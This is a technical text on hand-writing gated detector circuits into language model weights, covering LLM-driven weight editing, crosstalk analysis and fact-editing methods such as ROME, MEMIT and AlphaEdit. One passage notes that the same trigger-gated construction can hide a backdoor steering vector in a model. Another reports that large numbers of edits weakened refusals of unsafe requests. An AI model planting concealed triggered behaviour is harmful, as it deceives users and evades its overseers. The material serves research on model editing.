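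Chawla and Dhiman therefore use the host to determine when to tell a story. An external program prompts the host to classify whether a message requests a story, then compares its scores for "yes" and "no". Isolating the circuit did not make this classification more reliable. In their test, the 0.8B host correctly classified all 30 story requests, but 4 of the 30 other messages also went to the story generator, including requests for a haiku and for the history of the Eiffel Tower. The 4B host classified all 60 messages correctly.

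To use the host's own concepts, a detector has to sit after the layers that compute them and read the directions that hold them. Adding private dimensions therefore doesn't reduce the read crosstalk. These dimensions help only once the detector has produced its signal, because the host's layers can't overwrite a signal stored there and don't respond to it directly. The signal still affects those layers slightly through normalisation, because it lengthens the stream vector.

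A detector meant to change the host's behavior eventually has to write to directions that the host reads, which brings back write crosstalk whenever it fires. If the detector only has to raise an alarm, it can leave its signal in a private dimension for outside software to read. But software with access to the stream can also apply the key itself, and then the host needs no new weights.

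## Writing a gated detector into existing units

A detector that reads the host's concepts has to be inside the host's layers, and the simplest place is an MLP unit that the host hardly uses. Most of the evidence about such units comes from experiments in late 2026 in which one language model edited another. The editing models mainly used linear algebra that an engineer can repeat with a short script, so their results apply to hand-written circuits in general.

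### Weight-space programming

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads and edits another network's weights without gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported the first examples in 2026, using GPT-6 Astra. Kundu (2026) summarises their eight experiments in *Same Fix, Different Weights* and repeats them with Claude Opus 5.5.

One experiment edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeated itself on maths problems until it hit the token limit. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream, and subtracted that direction from the value vectors of 64 units in each layer. The edit changed 131,072 weights (2 × 64 × 1,024) and raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%. Kundu got similar gains, from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, but Claude's edits acted on the output, rescaling the final normalisation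 and changing the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. In both studies, edits to Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, did not help. The successful edits therefore removed an obstacle to a skill Qwen already had, which is easier than adding a new one.

Astra can also write new computations, at least in small standalone networks. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment with the game Breakout, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original. Networks for mirrored and upside-down boards, which exist nowhere else, averaged 515. The original network contained weights of up to 1,000, which made its units act as on/off switches. Such large weights are safe when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but in a host network a weight of 1,000 would turn a stray reading of 0.01 into an input of 10.

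Editors usually need to run the host network as well as read its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested a model that could not run code, and concluded that it read weights using only local arithmetic and prior expectations.

### Sixteen examples and fifty runs

Skianis and Likas tested insertion under controlled conditions. Their main host was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the tasks were antonyms, capital cities, past tenses, English-to-French translation, doubling a number and adding 7 to it. The editors were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. In each trial, the editor received sixteen worked pairs, the exact prompt format of the test and a Python session in which it could overwrite any of the host's weights. It could run the host at most fifty times, on up to 64 prompts at once, and each generated token counted as a separate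 run. A filter rejected code that computed gradients.

The goal was for the host to perform the task with no examples in the prompt. Without editing, Qwen scored 0.3% on average with no examples and 89.3% with all sixteen.

Earlier research had found that worked examples act largely by adding a vector, called a task vector, to the residual stream, and that this vector is nearly the same for every query. The instructions didn't mention task vectors, but 95 of 138 annotated runs used the term or its synonym "function vector", and in 89 of them the main strategy was to write the vector into the weights. A language model made these annotations and no human checked them, so Skianis and Likas also examined the weights. Of 87 completed runs, 32 had written a gated key-value unit, the most common single construction. Another 17 kept the existing keys and changed only the values, across a whole output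 matrix. The other 38 changed embeddings or other matrices.

### From examples to three vectors

Skianis and Likas also wrote the construction as a fixed script, which produced the antonym unit described at the start. The script records the host's activations on each of the sixteen queries by itself, on each query preceded by the other fifteen pairs, and on eight ordinary English sentences.

The value $v$ is the change that the examples cause in the stream at the final token, averaged over the sixteen queries and multiplied by 1.0 or 1.3. The script tries every layer in the middle half of the network and keeps the layer and multiplier that score best on 30 development items.

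The script fits the key $k$ by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, so that $k \cdot x$ is close to 1 at the final token of the task prompts and close to 0 at other positions and in the ordinary sentences. This key is closely related to the whitened key of the earlier section, with the ridge penalty in the role of $\lambda$. Qwen's MLP units have no bias, so the script cannot subtract a constant from the reading. Instead, it builds the constant into the key, along the average activation that all tokens share to some extent.

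As in the construction given earlier, the script sets both input vectors of the unit to $\alpha k$, here with $\alpha = 5$, and scales the output vector so that a full match adds exactly $v$. Since $\mathrm{silu}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a match of $s = k \cdot x$ adds

$$s^2\,\frac{\sigma(\alpha s)}{\sigma(\alpha)}\; v .$$

Each input vector supplies one factor of $s$. The ratio of sigmoids is below 1 for any match weaker than 1, and it suppresses negative matches, which squaring alone would make positive.

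### How much a weak match lets through

The table compares this unit with a plain ReLU unit that has the same key and no bias.

| Match $s$ | Share of $v$ added by a ReLU unit | Share added by the gated unit ($\alpha = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.236 | 0% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 0.236 | 24% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.236 | 124% | 153% |

A match of 0.236 is the typical noise calculated earlier for a random key with fifty active features. Squaring reduces the leak from 24% to 5.6%, and the sigmoid ratio reduces it further to 4.3%. The squaring requires both input vectors to contain the key. If only the vector in $W_{\text{gate}}$ contained it, and the other gave a constant response, the leak would be 18%.

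The average leak also has a simple form. Because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, symmetric noise with variance $k_f/d$, for $k_f$ active features in $d$ dimensions, gives an average contribution of

$$\frac{k_f/d}{2\,\sigma(\alpha)}\; v ,$$

or 2.8% of $v$ in this example. The corresponding figure for the ReLU unit is 9.4%. This average does not cancel over a long text, so it acts like a small constant bias along $v$. It shrinks with the variance of the noise, so a key with half the noise leaks only a quarter as much.

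But squaring makes the output vary more when the condition holds. If the match varies between 0.764 and 1.236, the unit adds between 58% and 153% of $v$. A circuit that depends on a consistent signal, such as one that compares several detectors, would need a later stage whose output levels off.

Dense, overlapping keys become a bigger problem when a network holds many of them. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote science facts into a two-layer transformer, which then answered 36.1% of four-option questions correctly. A sparse table that Claude designed scored 50.8%. Each key in the table has about seven non-zero entries out of 3,368, and only the best-matching rows affect the answer. The transformer did worse than keyword search over the same sentences, which is consistent with interference between its keys, though the transformer and the table also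 differ in other ways.

### Choosing which units to overwrite

Each MLP layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 4,864 units. The script overwrites the unit with the smallest product of average absolute activation and value length, a measure very similar to the one given earlier for near-silent units. Overwriting a unit doesn't change the host's architecture, so the edited model needs no extra memory and runs in the same software.

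Replacing the old unit did little measurable harm. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, was 17.34 before the one-unit edits and 17.35 after. However, the script checks for silent units on only eight sentences and a few dozen task prompts, and the perplexity test covers only 12,288 tokens. Both samples are far too small to reveal a unit that matters only on rare inputs.

Several editors added a second unit to correct the first. In the scripted version, it sits one layer later, and its value is the remaining difference between the edited host and the host with examples. One likely reason for this difference is that later attention layers keep attending to examples in the prompt, which the edited host lacks. The second unit raised accuracy by one or two points on antonyms, capitals and past tenses, and lowered it by nearly three on translation. The two versions ran on different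 numbers of data splits, so these differences are weak evidence either way.

The value may also need correcting. An average over sixteen queries contains traces of the sixteen words used, and in some runs Gemini removed them by projecting the embeddings of the training words out of $v$. The traces dominated when GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Skianis and Likas also tried as an editor, rewrote one unit in the last layer for antonyms. The new value mostly raised the scores of the sixteen training answers, and accuracy was 93.8% on those examples but 2.6% on new words.

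### Accuracy compared with fine-tuning

Skianis and Likas compared the editors with several fine-tuning methods on the same sixteen pairs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small matrices that it adds to the attention weights. Rank-one fine-tuning adds the product of a trained column and a trained row to one MLP matrix.

| Method | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Median weights changed |
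|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4,358,075 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| Rank-one fine-tuning | 88.2% | 88.2% | 4,358,143 |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 87.9% | 22,020,064 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.5% | 86.5% | 494,018,107 |

Fine-tuning always finishes, but some editors ran out of turns. For the hosts those editors were working on, the second column gives accuracy with each host as the editor left it. No difference between editors and fine-tuning remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

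The comparison also favors the editors, because they had already learned what antonyms and capitals are. In about half of the runs that Skianis and Likas checked, the editor had added pairs of its own, which covered up to 98% of the hidden test inputs for a task. With the extra pairs, the fine-tuning methods in the table reached 88.2% to 90.7%. In a separate test that limited the editors to the original sixteen pairs, Gemini scored 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, both below every fine-tuning method. Writing by hand can therefore roughly match fine-tuning on these tasks, but there is little sign that it does better.

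Fable's median of 8,512 changed weights is about three units' worth, at 2,688 weights per unit. Rank-one fine-tuning changes all 4.4 million entries of a matrix, but only about 5,800 numbers determine the whole change, so it isn't a more complicated edit than Fable's. The advantage of the smaller edit is that an engineer can list the units it occupies, read their keys and values, and switch them off.

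The fixed script averaged only 59.2%, with scores between 82% and 90% on antonyms, capitals and past tenses, 37.5% on translation and almost nothing on arithmetic. An ungated version also failed on arithmetic, which suggests the problem is the value, not the gate. Adding the same vector for every query can indicate which operation the host should perform, but the host still has to perform it. The editors did better largely because they changed method when the vector failed. In one past-tense run, Fable found a wording that the host already answered correctly and edited the host to process the test format the same way.

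A single gated unit is therefore most promising when the host can already do what the detector is meant to trigger. In a separate experiment, Gemini wrote gated units into the final layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the model then reasoned step by step without being asked. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 41.0% to 57.0%, close to the 60.0% from adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and perplexity did not change.

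Some edits may not need a language model. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, built a fixed pipeline of measurements and linear-algebra edits. It scored 83.3% at choosing and applying edits automatically, compared with 33.3% for a 27-billion-parameter language model with the same tools. Yao tested only a limited set of structured edits and did not test whether the pipeline can design a new detector.

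### What the gate protects

The ungated script shows how much the gate contributes. It finds a unit that fires at a nearly constant level $\bar a$ and adds $v/\bar a$ to that unit's value, so the host receives about $v$ at every token.

| | Unedited | Gated | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited task | 0.3% | 59.2% | 56.2% |
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 17.34 | 17.35 | 47.14 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 66.5% | 67.8% | 58.8% |
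| Loss on the other five tasks, with examples | – | 0.4 points | 25.6 points |

The gate protected ordinary text with no visible loss of accuracy. Without the gate, perplexity was 2.7 times the original, or about one extra nat of loss per token.

The loss of only 0.4 points on other tasks may understate the damage, because the test put sixteen examples in front of each query. The key matches prompts without examples, and examples change the stream at the final token, so the unit is probably less active in this test than it would be on a bare query. Accuracy on bare queries can't be used to measure the damage either, because the unedited host already gets almost all of them wrong. The editors' own updates, whose keys and values varied more, lowered scores on the other tasks by between 5.8 and 12.9 points on average.

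### The key responds to the prompt format

Activations measure more directly what the detectors respond to. In 23 runs with working key-value units, the largest unit had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text. Only four of these units responded at least twice as strongly to their own task as to the others. Since activation grows roughly with the square of the match, other tasks must match the key about 80% as well as its own task does.

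This can happen because of how the script fits its key. The negative examples are other positions in the prompt and ordinary sentences, so a direction that marks the end of an Input/Output prompt separates them from the positive examples almost perfectly. The fit doesn't reward distinguishing antonyms from capitals, but it would if the negatives included prompts for other tasks. The host may not supply enough information at that token to make the distinction, though some editors that had to fit two tasks into one model did separate them by the type of input word.

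A key fitted to the format also misses cases when the wording changes. Skianis and Likas tested the same edited hosts with "Q: hot A:" in place of "Input: hot Output:".

| Method | Original wording | Question-and-answer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 16.0% |
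| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 12.8% |
| Rank-one fine-tuning | 88.2% | 48.1% |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuned models also lost accuracy, but less. The problem persisted in a larger host, Qwen2.5-7B, where Fable's edits scored between 94% and 99% on three tasks in the original wording but averaged 1.9% in the new wording.

The editors had been told that the test would use only one wording, so a narrow key was a reasonable choice. In 18 further runs, Skianis and Likas gave Astra a list of four wordings and said that the score would be the average over them. Average accuracy over the four rose from 32% to 78%, compared with 88% for examples in the prompt. But accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and average perplexity rose from 17.5 to 19.9. The median edit grew sixteenfold to 8.7 million weights, about as many as in two whole MLP matrices.

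Even then, the edits covered little beyond the listed wordings. On five wordings that Astra had not been given, accuracy was 20.9%, about the same as fine-tuning on one wording (17.1% to 29.8%) and far below the 79.9% from putting the examples in the prompt. Listing more wordings may therefore extend the detector only to those wordings. An engineer who wants to detect a meaning needs positive examples that share the meaning and little else, and has to keep some forms out of the fit to test whether the key generalises. Where software fixes the format, as with a standard system prompt, detecting the format may be enough.

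### Reusing what the host already computes

In WeightCode, the system from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program that measures the host network and computes an edit from the measurements. The system has no single standard construction, and the edit can go wherever the host already has something useful.

The clearest detector is in a small image classifier, a vision transformer with 3.7 million weights. The program measures how random noise in an image shifts the vectors that represent its patches. In each of three blocks, it then overwrites two MLP units that hardly respond to clean images. Each rewritten unit's key makes it fire when a patch vector moves in the noise direction, and its value subtracts the measured shift. Interventions confirmed that these units cause the gain on noisy images and that their inactivity on clean images preserves accuracy there.

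Other programs modify representations that the host already uses. In SCAN, a test in which a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the host's training data contained "jump" only on its own, and the host got every combination wrong. The program moved the embedding of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run" and added an output row for the new action. This changed 257 weights, raised accuracy on the combinations from 0% to 99.8% and left the old commands unchanged. Training on commands generated from the same grammar changed 152,718 weights and reached 99.6%.

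Reusing what a network has already learned can simplify a detector as much as it simplified the SCAN edit. The transformer could already combine verbs with words such as "twice", so the edit only had to make the representation of "jump" resemble a verb's. If a host already responds correctly to one phrase, moving the representation of a related phrase toward it may be enough, without a new key or value. But the move also affects everything else that reads that representation. In SCAN there was little to disturb, because the old commands did not use "jump" in combinations.

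WeightCode had small side effects in the tests that Li and colleagues report. In another SCAN test, the program taught the host to combine "around" with "right". This raised accuracy from 17.6% to 89.6% and lowered accuracy on old commands by 0.3 points. A navigation network learned a new pickup action from eight demonstrations and succeeded 98.4% of the time. Its success rate on the old task rose by 0.4 points.

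Li and colleagues kept side effects low partly by rejecting harmful edits. A session could check eight candidate edits. For image classifiers, it discarded any candidate whose net loss exceeded 20 correct answers on 4,000 clean images, and kept the best of the rest. If none qualified, the host stayed unchanged. Because the limit applies to the net loss, an edit that broke 300 correct answers and fixed 290 wrong ones would still pass. An engineer inserting a detector may care about all 300, and would then need to count broken and fixed answers separately.

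### Adding units instead of overwriting them

An engineer can also leave the existing units unchanged and add new ones. Transformer-Patcher (Huang et al., 2023) does this to correct a model's mistakes, adding one neuron for each correction. Skianis and Likas compare the gates in their editors' units to this method and to a backdoor that Yin et al. (2026) hide in a model's weights by letting a trigger switch on a steering vector, so the same construction can serve a harmless detector or a concealed one.

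Rivadeneira Quintero extended the idea from single neurons to whole algorithms. The agent, also running on Claude Opus 5.5, added attention heads and MLP units inside the existing layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. It used class averages and linear discriminants to find how the host model represents features such as the digit or name at a position. It then designed a circuit around those features and simulated it before writing the weights. One circuit multiplies numbers of up to 20 digits using 100 heads and 6,252 units, all in the first 12 of Qwen's 28 layers. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits, but the circuits were exact on the longer test problems. A LoRA with the same budget solved at most 2.1% of those.

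These circuits have a stricter gate than the squared match in Qwen's own units. The agent groups heads or units and multiplies each group's output by a separate gate. The gate is a product of ReLUs or step functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the stream plus a constant. The gate is exactly zero below its threshold, so weak matches produce no output. In the final circuits, 9,211 of 9,247 groups have this kind of gate.

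Rivadeneira Quintero combined circuits for six reasoning tasks in each host and compared the result with the unmodified model at the same 32-bit precision. The modified and unmodified models made identical predictions over 1,023,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and gave identical answers to 15,845 questions from five other tests. Of the 45 separate circuits, 4 had small side effects. In 54 of 55 sessions, none of the host's original weights changed.

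| | Location of the circuit | What it uses from the host | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skianis and Likas, one-unit script | A near-silent MLP unit | The shift caused by examples | Perplexity up 0.01; other tasks down 0.4 points |
| Li and colleagues | Idle MLP units, embeddings or attention weights | Directions and embeddings for known inputs | Old commands and missions between −0.3 and +0.4 points |
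| Rivadeneira Quintero | New heads and units in existing layers | Representations of digits, names and similar features | No change on Wikipedia text with six circuits; small effects from 4 of 45 single circuits |

The hosts and tests differ too much for the last column to rank the methods. Wikipedia text is also an easy test for a circuit triggered by a particular kind of prompt. The gate in one published circuit depends on the task's system prompt, and Rivadeneira Quintero warns that inputs similar to the task can still trigger a circuit. Some circuits lost accuracy when the wording changed. A gate that outputs exactly zero below its threshold prevents leaks from weak matches, but a related prompt may match strongly enough to open it.

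New units also make the model harder to deploy, because the checkpoint needs custom model code to run the added groups and any software that serves the host has to support that code. Overwriting an existing unit requires no custom code, so it suits a small detector that can tolerate a slight leak. The extra code is easier to justify for a circuit that must do exact arithmetic or needs more units than the host can spare.

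## Restricting an edit so that known features are spared

A gate protects the host network by keeping a circuit inactive on inputs it isn't meant for. An engineer can also choose the weight change so that a known set of inputs gives the same output as before. Researchers who write facts into language models have worked on this since 2022 and have tried it with up to 10,000 edits in one model. Their edits have no gate, so only the choice of weight change protects the host.

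### An output matrix as a memory

The output matrix $W$ of an MLP layer maps the activations of all the layer's units at a token to the vector that the layer adds to the stream. Fact editors treat $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. A memory key, unlike the key of a single unit, is the whole list of activations that enters $W$ (4,864 entries in Qwen2.5-0.5B). Its value is the output of $W$ for that list.

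ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes one stored pair. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it takes the memory key $k_e$ at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in a middle layer, and uses gradient optimisation to find a value $v_e$ that makes the model answer "Rome". The new matrix $\hat W$ must satisfy $\hat W k_e = v_e$ exactly. Among all such matrices, ROME takes the one that least disturbs, in total squared error, the outputs for a sample of memory keys, stored as the columns of $K$. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives $(\hat W - W)\,KK^\top = \Lambda k_e^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$, and the constraint fixes $\Lambda$:

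$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_e - Wk_e)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^\top}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}, \qquad C = KK^\top .$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix, this is the simplest closed-form edit from the background section. Otherwise $C^{-1}$ turns the edit away from directions that the sample uses heavily, just as whitening did for a detector's key. (Editors call $C$ a covariance matrix, although they don't subtract the mean.)

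MEMIT, which followed in 2023, inserts many facts at once. It replaces ROME's exact requirement with a compromise between fitting the new pairs $(K_1, V_1)$ and leaving the outputs for old memory keys $K_0$ alone:

$$\min_\Delta\; \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2 ,$$

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\bigl(\lambda K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\bigr)^{-1} .$$

For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's edit multiplied by $q/(1+q)$, where $q = k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e/\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ protects old outputs better but moves the edited output less of the way to its new value. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

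### How far one edit moves other outputs

Let $\delta = v_e - Wk_e$ be the change that the edit makes at its target. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what ROME's formula does to any other memory key $k_j$. Its output moves by $p(k_e,k_j)\,\delta$, where

$$p(k_e,k_j) = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e} = \frac{(C^{-1/2}k_e)\cdot(C^{-1/2}k_j)}{\lVert C^{-1/2}k_e\rVert^2} .$$

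The coefficient $p$ is the overlap of the two memory keys after whitening, divided by the squared length of the edited key. At $p = 0.1$, the old output changes by a tenth of the edit. The edit leaves the old output unchanged only if the two keys are perpendicular after whitening, and keys that are perpendicular in the raw activations may not meet this condition.

After $n$ edits, the old output has moved by

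$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,\delta_i .$$

Each $\delta_i$ modifies the matrix left by the earlier edits. A later edit therefore has to cancel any change they made to the output for its key as well as install its own value, so the edit can be larger than it would have been in an unedited model.

### Measured overlaps

Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for every pair among 128 subjects from CounterFact, a standard collection of facts for testing edits, in each layer of eleven models. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama 2, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found overlaps in every layer. The values were centred on a sharp peak at zero, with long tails, and the peak was sharper in larger models.

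The largest overlaps matter most to an engineer. Random directions in 4,864 dimensions typically overlap by 0.014 and almost never by more than 0.1. But in the first layer of GPT-J, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a $p$ of 1.00, as did "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". An edit in that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's. No choice of $C$ can separate two identical memory keys, so the engineer has to edit a layer where they differ.

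Hu and colleagues conclude that interference accumulates linearly with the number of edits. Their sum also allows slower growth. If overlaps are 0.01 and the edits are of equal size, a thousand of them move an old output by ten whole edits when all the contributions line up, but by only about a third of one edit when they point in unrelated directions. Some results for Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, look closer to linear. The thesis reports how many of 5,000 trivia facts Llama 2 7B retained after successive edits:

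| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

ROME's retention fell by about 0.9 points per edit over the first 10 edits, 1.1 over the next 15 and 0.6 over the last 25. Retention measures disturbance only indirectly, because a fact counts as retained until the disturbance is large enough to change the answer.

### Confining the change to unused directions

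AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the penalty on old outputs with a restriction on the weight change. It computes $K_0K_0^\top$ from a sample of memory keys to preserve, finds the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are practically zero, and builds the matrix $P$ that projects onto their span. Every change must have the form $\Delta P$. If a preserved memory key $x$ has no component in those directions, then $Px = 0$, so the layer's output for $x$ and everything that later layers compute from that output stay exactly the same.

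For one fact with change $\delta$, and with a small constant $\lambda$ for numerical stability, the solution is

$$\Delta P = \frac{\delta\,(Pk_e)^\top}{\lVert Pk_e\rVert^2 + \lambda} .$$

The edit can use only the part of $k_e$ that remains after the projection. If that part is small, the change has to be large to deliver $\delta$, and once $\lVert Pk_e\rVert^2$ falls below $\lambda$, the change delivers less than half of $\delta$.

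A three-dimensional memory is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose preserved inputs have a mean square of 1 along the first direction, 0.01 along the second and 0.0001 along the third, and the new memory key is $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. Each edit below adds exactly $\delta$ at that key. The middle columns give the share of $\delta$ that each edit adds for an input of strength 1 along a single direction.

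| Edit | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Typical disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with no protection | 67% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Projection, cutoff 0.02 | 0% | 60% | 120% | 6.1% |
| Projection, cutoff 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 150% | 1.5% |
| ROME | 0.01% | 0.7% | 150% | 1.5% |

The last column is the root mean square over preserved inputs, and by that measure any protection is far better than none. But with the cutoff at 0.02, the second direction is disturbed more than under the plain edit. Its mean square of 0.01 could come from a feature that appears with strength 1 at one token in a hundred. Because 0.01 is below the cutoff, the projection treats the direction as unused and moves part of the edit there, so each time the feature appears, the layer adds 60% of the new value to its output. ROME has no cutoff and protects each direction according to how strongly it appears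 in the sample.

All four edits change the third direction a lot, because the new key has to produce its value in some direction. An engineer can only choose that direction and hope that nothing important uses it.

### Why the protection is only approximate

The preserved set is always a sample. A thousand memory keys from Qwen2.5-0.5B can occupy at most 1,000 of the 4,864 dimensions, so at least 3,864 directions appear unused because the sample is small. The next thousand tokens would use some of them. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that a large sample has the opposite problem. $K_0K_0^\top$ then typically has full rank, so no direction is completely unused and the exact null space contains only the zero vector.

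AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a cutoff, such as 0.02, as zero. Liu, Liu and Li measured the resulting leakage, the total change in the outputs for preserved memory keys, during 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. The leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's, although MEMIT is not claimed to leave those outputs unchanged.

The cutoff does give an upper limit on average damage. If $C$ holds mean squares, as in the example, and the cutoff is $\varepsilon$, the mean squared disturbance to the preserved sample is at most

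$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert Pk_e\rVert^2} .$$

With a cutoff of 0.02, this limit allows a typical disturbance of up to 19% of the edit in the example, compared with the actual 6.1%. It does not bound the disturbance to a rare feature on the tokens where that feature appears. For inputs that matter, the engineer can compute $\lVert Px\rVert^2/\lVert x\rVert^2$, the fraction of the memory key's squared length that the projection leaves exposed to the edit. The effect of a 0.02 cutoff also depends on the scale of the host's activations, so setting the cutoff relative to the host's own eigenvalues is safer than copying it from a paper.

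### Thousands of edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) ran the published code with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one for 99.3% of the facts, close to the original claim of 98.9%. Specificity, measured with questions about closely related subjects that the edits should leave alone, fell from 89.5% to 69.0% on that model and from 85.1% to 60.0% on Llama 3.2 1B. On ZsRE, a second benchmark whose control questions are less closely related to the edits, specificity didn't fall in any of the three original models. Projection thus seems to protect unrelated facts much better than neighbouring ones, and near misses reveal the same weakness in a detector's key.

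Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce two of AlphaEdit's published scores on Llama 3 8B. The consistency score, which compares longer generated text with the edited fact, was 3.4 instead of 32.4, slightly below the unedited model's 3.6. The fluency score, based on the entropy of the generated text, was 569.5 instead of 622.5, also close to the unedited model's 568.7. They could not explain the consistency gap and report it as an open issue. Until someone resolves it, the high success rates support only the claim that the model prefers the right answer when prompted for it.

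When Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on general language tasks and made the models less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

The tests in *BetaEdit* are harder because they insert one fact at a time and count an edit as successful only when the model gives the new answer the highest probability. The table gives success rates on CounterFact after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits.

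| Host | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 97.0%, 85.3%, 0% | 98.5%, 0%, 0% | 98.0%, 90.3%, 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.8%, 74.5%, 27.2% | 98.9%, 95.9%, 82.6% | 98.8%, 96.6%, 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3%, 87.1%, 0% | 97.3%, 0%, 0% | 96.8%, 89.0%, 73.2% |

A score of zero here means the model is ruined, not just that the edits are lost. In two of the three hosts, MEMIT's soft penalty kept working for more edits than AlphaEdit's projection. This fits the small example, since a penalty still gives weak directions some protection. BetaEdit combines the two. It keeps the projection, adds back the penalty on preserved outputs, and recomputes $P$ every 1,000 edits so it also covers the facts already inserted. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B, removing either the penalty or the recomputed projection reduced the CounterFact score to zero at 5,000 edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) also finds that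 AlphaEdit's fixed projection suits the model less and less as edits accumulate, and updates the projection after each edit.

All the methods in the table penalise changes to earlier edits, and doing so matters more than the choice between projection and penalty. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, success after 2,000 edits was 95.6% with the penalty on changes to earlier edits and zero without it. This penalty also preserved the model's general abilities. Liu, Liu and Li attribute this to smaller total changes, because successive edits no longer push the matrix repeatedly in the same directions. Their proof assumes that no two edits partly cancel each other.

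Even BetaEdit loses locality. After 10,000 edits, its specificity had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 14.0% to 3.8% on Qwen3 4B. (These scores start low because they require the correct answer to be the model's first choice.)

### Protection can make an edit sensitive to wording

An edit should apply to every way of asking about the fact, so it has to respond to a range of memory keys. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that $C^{-1}$ makes this harder. Rewording a prompt changes the memory key slightly, and $C^{-1}$ magnifies any part of that change that lies along a rarely used direction.

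They tested this on 200 cases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct where an edit changes several facts about the same subject. Rewording the prompt moved the edit's output by an average of 26.1 with ordinary whitening and 17.4 when they replaced $C$ with the identity matrix. They also measured how much random noise they could add to the inserted value before the model stopped giving the right answer. This tolerance averaged 23.3 for these joint edits, so the average shift exceeded it with ordinary whitening but not with the identity matrix. For an edit to a single fact, the tolerance was 92.9, so the effect may do little harm when an engineer inserts one value for one condition.

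Liu, Si and colleagues go further and call the covariance redundant, because memory keys for different subjects have an average cosine similarity of only 0.04. That average can hide the identical pairs that Hu and colleagues found, and it isn't negligible over many edits. If each edit overlaps by 0.04 and the effects are all in the same direction, the interference from 25 edits is as large as one full edit. Dropping the covariance may be reasonable for a few edits to well-separated subjects, but the low average doesn't show that it is safe in general.

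The engineer can also keep the covariance and give the solver several wordings. In MEMIT's formula, each wording adds a column to $K_1$, paired with the same target value in $V_1$. The edit then has to respond correctly along the directions in which those wordings differ.

### Can an edit be both local and general?

Guo claims a stricter limit. The argument treats the host as a linear memory with $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, and calls $\alpha = n/d$ the superposition ratio. Perfect generality means that the edited feature gets its new value exactly, and perfect locality means that no other feature's value changes. Requiring zero change at $n-1$ other keys is too many conditions for $d-1$ remaining degrees of freedom when $\alpha > 1$. Guo concludes that an edit of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ must change the average other feature by at least

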